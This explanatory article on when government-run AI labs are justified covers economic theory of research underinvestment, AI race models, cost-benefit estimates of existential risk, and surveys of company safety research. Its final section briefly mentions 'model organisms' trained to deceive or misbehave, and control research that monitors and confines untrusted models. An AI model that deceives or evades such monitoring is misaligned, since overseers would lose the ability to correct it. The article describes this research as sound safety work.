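# State-run AI labs for research the market neglects: when public frontier research is justified

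## What is a state-run AI lab, and who wants one?

A state-run AI lab is a research organisation that a government owns, or funds and directs, and that does technical work on AI itself. Some people argue that a government should set one up only for goals that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety research, independent testing of AI systems, or science with no paying customer. This is a different reason from wanting to win a race to the most capable AI, but governments and think tanks often combine the two, and add a wish to depend less on foreign suppliers.

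### How AI models are made, and by whom

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", together with the code that runs them. Developers set these numbers through training. A program feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to reduce that error. The long first stage of training gives the model a general ability to continue text. Further training, on worked examples and graded attempts at tasks, produces a model that can follow instructions and work through problems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached to date, so a model that qualified a year ago may no longer do so.

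Training a model, running it for users and doing research all take compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Research needs compute because testing an idea usually means training or probing models many times. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats a lab as dividing its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. It cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A public lab without customers would not need chips to serve them, but it would also have no revenue to buy chips for research.

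Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In interpretability, one branch of it, researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts or steps of reasoning, so they don't have to rely on the model's own description of itself. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of hacking tasks on a sealed network or a scenario that gives the model a chance to cheat.

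How much of this an outsider can do depends on their access to the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a university group can study its internal workings. Many other models run on the developer's own servers and are available only through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. An outsider can test how such a model behaves but cannot examine its internal workings.

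Companies make nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6 percent), collaborations between industry and academia five, academia alone one, and everyone else two. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or frequent citation, so the count is not exhaustive, and it includes models that are not at the frontier. It probably overstates universities' share of frontier models, since the models with the most training compute all come from industry.

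According to the same survey, developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code and made that code open source for four. Stanford HAI warns that this limits outsiders' ability to reproduce results and verify safety claims.

### What a state can do about AI

Most ways a state can act on AI involve no lab. It can regulate, as the European Union does with its AI Act, and leave the technical work to others. It can buy AI services from companies, or fund other people's research through grants. It can provide compute, as the EU did in July 2026 with a tender for large computing sites (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The United States has a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource, through which researchers can get computing power, data and models. In September the National Science Foundation said that a new operations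 center would coordinate this access (Klosowski, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, 2026). A state can also hold shares in AI companies and use them to steer those companies. Or it can run a lab, which means hiring the researchers, choosing the questions and doing the work itself.

A government that runs a lab, instead of funding research or buying products, mainly gains control over the research agenda. A funder chooses among the proposals it receives and a buyer among the products on offer, while the head of a lab can quickly move twenty people to a new problem.

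The fullest classification of these activities is in *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a US university policy centre. Sitaraman and Parek use "public AI" to mean government efforts to develop AI infrastructure at any of four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. They exclude regulation and open-source projects without government backing. They identify four approaches among programmes in Europe, Asia, the Gulf and North America.

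| Approach | Who does the technical work | Example | What the state gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Companies, mostly under contract | Pilot of the US research resource, which relies mainly on donated compute and model access | Speed | Stronger incumbents and little expertise of its own |
| Networked collaboration | Universities and non-profit institutes, with state money | Canada's AI institutes; New York State's Empire AI | Trained researchers, and work with no clear path to profit | Failure to reach the necessary scale, or to keep up funding |
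| State-corporate fusion | Companies that the state partly owns or strongly influences | China; the United Arab Emirates | A direct hand in what companies build | Public benefit and private gain become hard to tell apart |
| Public option | The government itself | Japan's ABCI computing system; AuroraGPT, a US model meant as a research assistant | Wider access, more competition, in-house skill | Large spending on staff and technology, for years |

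Different approaches coexist within one country, and even within one kind of resource. State-backed compute is a corporate donation in the US pilot, a university project in New York and a government service in Japan. The EU's RAISE scheme resembles the US pilot. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), the European Commission asks companies and foundations to pledge models, computing capacity and data to researchers, and the pledges must show support for science beyond the donor's direct commercial interests. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to sign up.

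A state-run lab that builds models for public use is a public option, but the two categories only partly overlap. A government can operate a supercomputer for other people's projects, as Japan does with ABCI, without doing research of its own. A government institute that only tests companies' models does technical work and is clearly a state-run lab, but it offers no alternative to those companies' products. Because Sitaraman and Parek set governance efforts aside, such an institute would also fall at least partly outside "public AI".

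Cases of state-corporate fusion are harder to classify. In the Emirates, members of the royal families invest in AI projects as private individuals and also head government agencies, and Sitaraman and Parek admit that the extent of government involvement is often unclear. In such cases, it helps more to ask who chooses an organisation's research programme than who owns it.

Their typology also includes a reason for running a lab that has little to do with its research results. A government with its own engineers knows better what to buy and what to regulate. Sitaraman and Parek go further and claim that outsourcing will "invariably" leave a state less knowledgeable about AI. They cite Jennifer Pahlka's *Recoding America*, which is about government's failures with digital technology in general, so their claim is best read as a plausible expectation about AI programmes. A government also doesn't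 need a frontier lab to gain this expertise, since a few dozen capable people in the right ministry might be enough.

### Three motives for a public lab

The motive behind the thesis is to fill research gaps. Advocates of public AI, as Sitaraman and Parek report them, say that public projects can concentrate on areas where profit-seeking companies might invest too little and on public goods, which many people can use at once and which are hard to withhold from those who do not pay. India plans to support language models trained on indigenous languages, many of which private developers are unlikely to serve. The Emirates' Falcon model is aimed at Arabic speakers for much the same reason. Companies may end up serving these languages after all, and a gap-filling lab should then drop the project, because the gap will have been filled. Such a lab also loses nothing when others copy its results,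 since copying spreads the benefit.

Advocates make a related argument that a few companies dominate several layers of the industry and that a public service would give them competition. This argument about market power is also based on a market failure, a case in which private incentives produce too much or too little of something, judged by its value to everyone. But the remedy is different, because a lab that competes with the dominant companies must build what they already sell, and the chips it uses for that are unavailable for work that nobody else does.

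Another motive is national independence, which means having AI that no foreign government or company can cut off. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries other than the US and China, could feasibly produce frontier models and is essential for safeguarding their sovereignty. European countries have since agreed on a joint venture with private partners, the European Future AI Lab. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is due to start in the second quarter of 2027 with over €1 billion in initial funding, and is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The fact that companies elsewhere already do the work is not an objection to such a lab, because its purpose is to provide a second source.

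A country may be able to gain some independence without a frontier model. In a discussion on Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economics, one advocate of a European effort responded to the objection that Europe couldn't win by proposing to stay "several tiers behind" on purpose, which would still preserve some options. A country with its own model would also still depend on chip suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia hardware. The designers of Britain's public research computers chose Intel chips for the machine at Cambridge to avoid tying themselves to Nvidia's software.

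A government may also want a state-run lab in order to beat its rivals, by having the most capable model or having it first. Publishing results would help those rivals, so such a lab has a reason for secrecy that a gap-filling lab mostly lacks. Much European discussion comes close to stating this motive. *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (Euronews, 2026) reports an EU envoy's warning in those terms. A few days later, political and business leaders met in Paris at President Macron's invitation and backed several industrial AI initiatives. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) presents the meeting as an attempt to close the gap with China and the United States. The goal of catching up takes the leading countries' position as the standard but leaves open what Europe wants that position for, which could be security of supply, prestige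 or military strength.

Whether a state-run lab has succeeded depends on why the government wanted it. Suppose a lab spends three years on a model that turns out somewhat worse than the best commercial one, and publishes everything about how it trained it. If the goal was to win a race, the lab has failed. If the goal was insurance against being cut off from commercial models, it has succeeded, provided its model is good enough to keep hospitals and ministries running. If the goal was to fill gaps in research, success depends on whether scientists can learn something from the published training record that they could not learn from the companies. They might, since few developers release their training code.

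### The case of "CERN for AI"

The popular slogan "CERN for AI" covers all of these aims. According to Chatham House, the founders of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, set it up in 1954 to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research on a scale beyond any single country's means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly proposed an AI counterpart at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, and others adopted the name. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, later catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that had used it. Some meant a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, and others meant an international institute that tests models. Others wanted to secure computing power for Europe or build frontier models jointly. When the GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, announced a debate on the subject, it asked whether the money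 should go to frontier training, socially useful applications or fundamental research, and whether there should be a central facility at all.

CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, runs the oldest organised campaign for a public AI lab. According to Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects*, it wants a publicly funded central hub with a network of research clusters, working on all aspects of AI, close to industry and in line with European values. From the start, its founders argued both that Europe's scattered researchers needed common priorities to close a research gap and that they needed more hardware to catch up with the United States and China. A rival group of scientists, ELLIS, preferred a network modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Critics of the slogan "CERN for AI" pointed out that computing power, unlike a collider, doesn't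 have to be in one place.

Other versions share almost nothing with CAIRNE's but the name. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian development effort, so that the technology is safe, secure and in the global interest, though he is not sure this is the right overall plan. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a version that would concentrate frontier training runs in one facility, alongside an international agency that monitors compute and can use chip import restrictions to enforce its rules. That version is meant to control a dangerous technology and has little to do with whether companies neglect particular research.

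The European Commission has also compared its initiatives to CERN, including its public investment programme InvestAI. When Swissinfo asked whether Switzerland, where CERN is based, might take part in the EU's initiative, a spokeswoman replied that the reference to CERN was symbolic. CAIRNE objected to the comparison. *The European Commission is playing with words*, published in Science|Business, sets out CAIRNE's view of what made CERN work, including a founding treaty, purely public money and independence from industry and from any single organisation, including the Commission. It concludes that none of the Commission's initiatives meets that standard.

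A single proposal can combine several motives. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants several countries to jointly govern an institution with enough compute for frontier work, so that it can build Europe's own models, do safety research and hold together alliances with like-minded states. In its longer proposal, the centre makes trustworthy AI the core mission and asks for €35 billion over three years. Sovereign models and safety research would draw on the same chips, so the director would have to decide which waits when resources were short. At least one supporter has since separated the aims. In an unsigned comment on Silicon Continent, someone who had co-written a "CERN for AI" paper reported having moved away from a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the frontier labs, but still thinking that Europe should build more compute.

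## Why would a market leave useful research undone?

Around 1960, the American economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained why profit-seeking firms would do too little research, especially basic research. AI adds two more problems. An accident may hurt people who never dealt with the developer, and a developer that spends time on safety may lose to a faster competitor.

### Why the firm that pays gets so little back

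In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Nelson reasoned from how a firm sets its research budget. The firm spends until another dollar of research would bring in less than a dollar of extra profit, ignoring benefits to anyone else. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 50 in total, of which the firm paying for it would receive 8. The project would leave the world 40 better off but the firm 2 worse off, so the firm declines. The other 42 would have gone to rivals who copied the result, scientists who built on it and customers who paid less for the product than it was worth to them. Economists call these benefits spillovers.

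Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why a firm captures so little of the value of its research. Research produces information, which costs a lot to find and very little to pass on. Once a firm has sold it to one buyer, that buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Even the first sale is hard, because a buyer cannot judge what the information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow gives the example of a long series of tests showing that a metal resists high heat. To collect the full value, the firm would have to charge everyone who used the metal for that property, everyone who tested related metals because of the discovery, and everyone who benefited from what those tests found. No patent office could run such a system. Firms also lose information when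 employees change jobs and take what they know with them.

Research is also risky. The return of 8 might be an average of one chance in five of earning 40 and four chances in five of earning nothing. A firm that could insure against failure would treat this as a sure 8, but nobody sells such insurance, because an insured team has less reason to succeed and the insurer cannot tell bad luck from lack of effort. A small firm will therefore value the project at less than 8. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

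Both problems are worst for basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research. Its value is harder to predict, and the eventual product may belong to an industry the firm isn't in. But Nelson allowed that a company with a very wide range of products has a better chance of using whatever turns up. He described Wallace Carothers's open-ended work on long-chain molecules at DuPont, which led to nylon. The largest AI companies, whose products range from chips to office software, are more like DuPont than the narrow firm in the theory, so they may neglect less research than the theory predicts.

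Nelson also argued that if some firms do basic research, society would gain from more of it. Those firms spend until their last dollar only just pays for itself, and because that dollar has spillovers too, society would gain from spending another. This holds only if public and private labs do comparable work at comparable cost, and basic research is too varied for anyone to be sure that they do. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson later judged that much of the argument had held up. The main exception was that people can sometimes patent basic results, and have done so, which caused its own problems.

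Stronger property rights solve only part of the problem. If a patent lets the firm in the example collect 15 instead of 8, it will do the research. But the price will drive some users away, and the total value may fall from 50 to, say, 35. Secrecy also reduces the total value by limiting who can use the results. Arrow argued that a firm makes money from information by restricting its use, although information that already exists is most valuable when everyone can use it. AI companies' secrecy about their training methods is consistent with this theory.

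Arrow also argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does. If an invention would raise a monopolist's profit from 6 to 10, the monopolist gains only 4 from inventing. A newcomer with no existing profits could gain the whole 10, if the invention is a large enough improvement. Arrow accepted that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention to itself, which would strengthen its incentive to invent.

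AI companies can do a lot of research and still neglect some kinds of it. American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank. The theory predicts a skew within that total, toward results that a company can sell or keep secret and away from results that mostly help others. CNAS also argues that certain categories of AI research will stay underfunded if only commercial incentives guide the money. Theory cannot settle which categories those are, because that is a question of fact.

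### Harm to people outside the transaction

Spillovers can also be negative. Suppose an AI accident would cost the developer 80 in lost sales and damages, and would cost society as a whole, including the developer, 500. Safety research costing 10 would make the accident ten percentage points less likely. The research would be worth 50 to society but only 8 to the developer, which is less than it costs, so the developer again has reason not to fund it.

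Courts can narrow the gap by making the developer pay for the damage. But they can't take more than the company has, so other people would still bear most of the loss from a very large accident. Insurance requirements and safety rules can narrow the gap further. Where the harm is mild and customers notice it quickly, as with a chatbot that makes up references, the developer bears much of the loss itself, so it has a good commercial reason to fix the problem. Market failure is therefore a much better argument for research on rare, severe or slow-moving harms than for "safety" research in general.

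### The race model

Competition can reduce safety even when every developer would bear the full harm of a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

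A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. On the other hand, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

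s = µ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The formula contains most of the model's results: more teams and more enmity reduce safety, and a higher µ, meaning that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, increases it.

Armstrong and colleagues derived separate formulas for cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With µ set to 1, so that dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the whole range of skill, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

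| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to take risks. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, but it makes the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

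The model has one race, one winner and no regulator, and it fixes in advance how much safety precautions slow a team down. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts, but they help show whether a state-run lab would raise or lower the risk. In the model, a government that enters the race as a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, assuming full enmity and no information. Research that lets teams take precautions with less delay should lower the risk, because a team then gains less by skipping them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. A state-run lab for neglected research could do that without joining the race.

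Other measures would reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the same model with a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profit, which would make losing the race less bad and would not require a state-run lab.

Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to restrain companies racing to build AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe. The players in this model race however large the catastrophe is, whereas in ordinary investment theory a firm gains more by waiting when a mistake would cost more. Intuitively, holding back offers little protection if a rival will go ahead anyway. Jones, a Stanford economist whose estimates of AI risk appear below, described the companies' situation to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in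 which each lab does what is rational for itself and all of them end up worse off.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that description. It argues that racing itself increases the risks, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers assume, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, racing isn't in a player's own interest, and better judgment could slow the race without any change in incentives. The disagreement depends on whether rivals respond to restraint. Talks and agreements deserve more of the effort if they do, while cheaper safety methods are more valuable if they don't, because even a developer determined to win might adopt them.

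### Evidence from cancer drugs and the human genome

Economists have tested parts of this theory in medicine, where they can count trials and follow individual discoveries. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied cancer trials. A US patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and companies usually file before they start testing a drug on patients, so each extra year of trials leaves them one year less of protected sales. Trials that measure survival take longer when patients live longer. For example, a trial in metastatic prostate cancer took three years, while one in localised prostate cancer took 18.

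Budish and colleagues found that companies put less research into cancers whose patients survive longer. This pattern was not apparent in blood cancers, where regulators accept quicker measures than survival, such as blood counts. That is evidence against the explanation that early-stage cancers simply offer fewer scientific opportunities. Publicly funded trials also favored short projects less than private trials did. The researchers estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias toward short projects.

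The drugs would have had paying customers, but limited patent terms and impatient investors were enough to push research toward quick results. AI has no equivalent of an 18-year trial, but a question that takes five years to answer is at a similar disadvantage in an industry that replaces its products several times a year. The study also gives a reason to hesitate before building a lab, because the remedies Budish and colleagues analysed (faster measures of success, targeted subsidies and changes to patents) all leave the research with existing organisations.

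The sequencing of the human genome comes closer to a contest between public and private labs. The publicly funded Human Genome Project released its data to everyone. Celera, a private company, sequenced the genome at the same time, but restricted redistribution of its data and charged companies for commercial use. The public project later sequenced the same genes, and by the end of 2003 all of them were free to use. Some genes had spent up to two years under Celera's restrictions, while others had been open from the start.

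Williams compared the two groups in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by about 20 to 30 percent. The genes did not fully catch up after the restrictions ended. These results are a gene-level measure of the underuse of information that Arrow described. But competition from Celera may have pushed the public project to work faster, so the world would not necessarily have been better off without the company.

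A later study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), limits the lesson. It compared successful and failed patent applications on human genes and found no sizeable effect of patents on later research. So the form of the restriction matters, and one can't assume that every private claim on knowledge holds science back. The genome case also shows that public research doesn't have to be done in one public lab. Governments and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for the project, and university centres and research institutes in several countries did much of the sequencing alongside government laboratories.

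### How much might AI safety work be worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied the method that governments use for road safety and pollution. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's model, people choose what share of income, s, to spend on lowering a single risk of extinction. The best choice satisfies

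s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious starting values are 0.01, 1 percent and 180, which give about 1.8 percent of GDP.

The full model needs more assumptions. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and strikes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

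| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
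| Future people count, in number equal to those alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other uncertain values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in nearly all the others. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, an initial risk of 0.1 percent is low enough to make zero spending best.

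Results like these do not require caring about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. A 1 percent risk is not an extreme estimate either. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

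The weak point is effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much of the risk a given sum would remove. Jones's simulations assume that spending a year's GDP would remove, on average, about half of the removable risk. The model's "mitigation" also includes more than research. Jones's main comparison is with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, and slowing AI down would count in the same way. The figures are therefore estimates of how much is worth giving up for safety, not a budget for laboratories. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* deals with research more directly. In its baseline, moving compute from customers to safety work early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. But it also has to assume how much safety knowledge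 a unit of compute produces.

One way around this problem is to calculate how much the spending would have to achieve to cover its cost, and then judge whether that is believable. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), the report *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses this method, called break-even analysis, to examine whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

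Jones's figures can be used for a rough calculation. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending one percent of US GDP, about $310 billion, is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least one in 11,000. A lab costing $1 billion a year would have to lower it by only one in 3.4 million. Almost any safety lab with a serious programme could claim to do that, and so could almost any other use of the same money. The calculation therefore supports spending money on the problem but doesn't help much in choosing between a lab and something else.

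### Why a market failure is not yet a case for a lab

The project that costs 10 and returns 8 to the firm needs a subsidy of slightly more than 2. If a government can identify such projects, it can get research worth 50 for that amount without hiring any scientists. They are hard to identify because companies also have an incentive to apply for money for work they would have done anyway, and a subsidy for that work changes only who pays for it. Economists call the difference that public money makes its additionality. Grants, prizes and legal duties on companies each handle this problem differently, and each is an alternative to a state-run lab.

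Governments also fail. Suppose a state-run lab takes on the same project, spends 30 where the firm would have spent 10, and has an even chance of success. The expected benefit is 25, so the public loses 5 even though the lab corrects a market failure. If the lab spent 20, it would still be worth having, but subsidizing the firm would have been better. A comparison that idealizes either the government or the market gives the wrong answer.

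Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance research, but he left open who should carry it out. He saw problems in deciding how much public money to spend and in making sure that people spend it well. He also reported the view of Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, that governments tend to avoid risky projects and to centralise too much. If so, a government might repeat the bias against risk that it was meant to correct. Arrow favoured a mixture of research contracts, for individuals as well as firms, and institutes funded by industry, government and philanthropists.

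Public research in general has an encouraging but disputed record. Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, argues that the United States rose to economic and technological dominance under scientific laissez-faire and predicts that new government science initiatives will fail. A common form of this objection is that public money displaces private money. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) responds by citing a World Bank review of recent studies, which found that public funding tended to increase firms' own research spending, though the studies varied widely in method and location. Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2023) quotes the economist Benjamin Jones's estimate that a dollar invested in science and innovation returns at least five. Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) warns that estimates of the return on federal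 research vary wildly with method and data.

In judging a gap-filling lab, the returns to different kinds of research are more informative than the average return. Sytsma and Scott (2026), in *The Composition of Federal R&D Spending and U.S. Productivity Growth*, found that increases in basic research brought the greatest returns of any kind of federal research, mainly through higher productivity. Nelson and Arrow would have expected this. But these results are for whole national research budgets, which are mostly spread across many organisations and fields. They are of little use in predicting whether one new AI institute would do well, especially if it hired people who would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere.

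### Five conditions for a state-run lab

The arguments above suggest five conditions that a proposed lab should meet. They are this reference's own synthesis, not an established test. A lab should meet all five, because strength on one does not make up for failure on another. For example, even very valuable research does not justify funding a lab that cannot produce it.

1. The work has high social value. Its expected benefit to everyone exceeds its cost and compares well with other uses of the same money, staff and compute. A large possible catastrophe is not enough by itself, since the research must also have some chance of making it less likely or less severe.

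2. The neglect is real. Companies, universities and charities are not doing the work on a sufficient scale and are unlikely to start soon. A plausible reason for neglect, such as large spillovers, is a starting point, but the evidence has to come from what these organisations actually do. The government should also be ready to stop when others take the work up.

3. The work needs a lab. Grants, prizes, purchases or rules would not bring it about as well or as cheaply. This is most plausible when nobody can specify the result in advance, when the research has to change direction quickly, or when it requires secrets that companies would not share with a private contractor.

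4. The government can run it. The lab can attract good researchers, get enough compute and access to models, and keep its programme through changes of minister. Otherwise the cost of 10 becomes 30.

5. The side effects are tolerable. The lab does not speed up a race, drain researchers from equally valuable work or spread dangerous methods. Publishing normally counts in a public lab's favour, but not when a result would help an attacker more than a defender.

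## Which AI research do companies neglect in practice?

AI companies do a great deal of safety research, so the claim that they neglect "safety" is too broad to test. Neglect is easier to judge for one research goal at a time, by looking at what a company would gain from the work and what companies have done so far. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because a company may do unprofitable work that its founders care about, and it may do useful work that it never publishes.

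### Which safety problems companies work on

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the best survey of company safety research, but it is now more than two years old. It covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched the companies' websites and a large archive of preprints, kept papers relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each one to a single research approach.

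Two approaches accounted for 50 of the 80 papers. Thirty-one were about enhancing human feedback, which means training models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and 19 were about interpretability. Another ten tried to make models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations. No other approach had more than three. There were no papers on multi-agent safety, which studies what goes wrong when AI systems interact, or on control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it is inclined to.

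Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, then asked what a company gains from each approach in reputation, easier regulatory compliance, and more useful products. Human feedback does well on this test because it makes chatbots more helpful. Interpretability research impresses the engineers a company wants to hire and may show how to build better models. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so their high number may reflect one company's interests more than the industry's incentives.

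The incentives are worse for "model organisms", models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so they can study the problem. This work can alarm the public and encourage regulation. It can also create evidence that a company knew about a danger, which would hurt it in court. Companies also have less reason to work on multi-agent safety, because if systems from three companies cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design" (new kinds of AI that would be safer from the start) to progress slowly without outside money or effort.

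Their count misses unpublished work and some published work. For example, DeepMind had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems whose papers did not match the search terms or had a first author from elsewhere. The gaps can also close quickly. Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed the idea of control with money from philanthropists, and companies had published nothing on it by mid-2024. Two years later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described in a long appendix how the company monitors its own models at work, confines them and blocks dangerous actions. If a public lab had been planned around control in 2024, companies might already have been doing the work by the time it opened.

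In *Expert Survey*, from the same think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which research would do the most good. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew from a list of 105, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They also rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The table sets some of their ratings beside the paper counts, but the match is approximate because the two studies divide the field differently.

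| Approach | Company papers, 2022–24 | Closest area in the survey | Importance | Progress from $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Training a model to imitate a person helped by earlier models | 4.00 | 3.22 |
| Interpretability | 19 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 |
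| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 |
| Control | 0 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 |

In these rows, companies did not publish most where experts saw the most promise. But each rating came from between three and nine people, so one different answer could change the order. The survey also measured importance, not neglect. Six of the ten most promising areas involved evaluations, and O'Brien and colleagues judged the testing of dangerous capabilities "undercapitalized relative to its importance", but that was mostly their own inference. Only five of the 31 respondents who favored the areas concerned with dangerous capabilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.

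Respondents rated some security work as very important but beyond a $10 million budget. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for likely progress. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible result from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Its agenda includes public investment in protections that no single company can justify commercially, since AI labs face attacks by foreign states. Three of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing to AI labs and governments, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. The economic reasoning is still plausible, because if a foreign state steals a model, the developer loses some sales but the danger from its misuse falls on everyone else.

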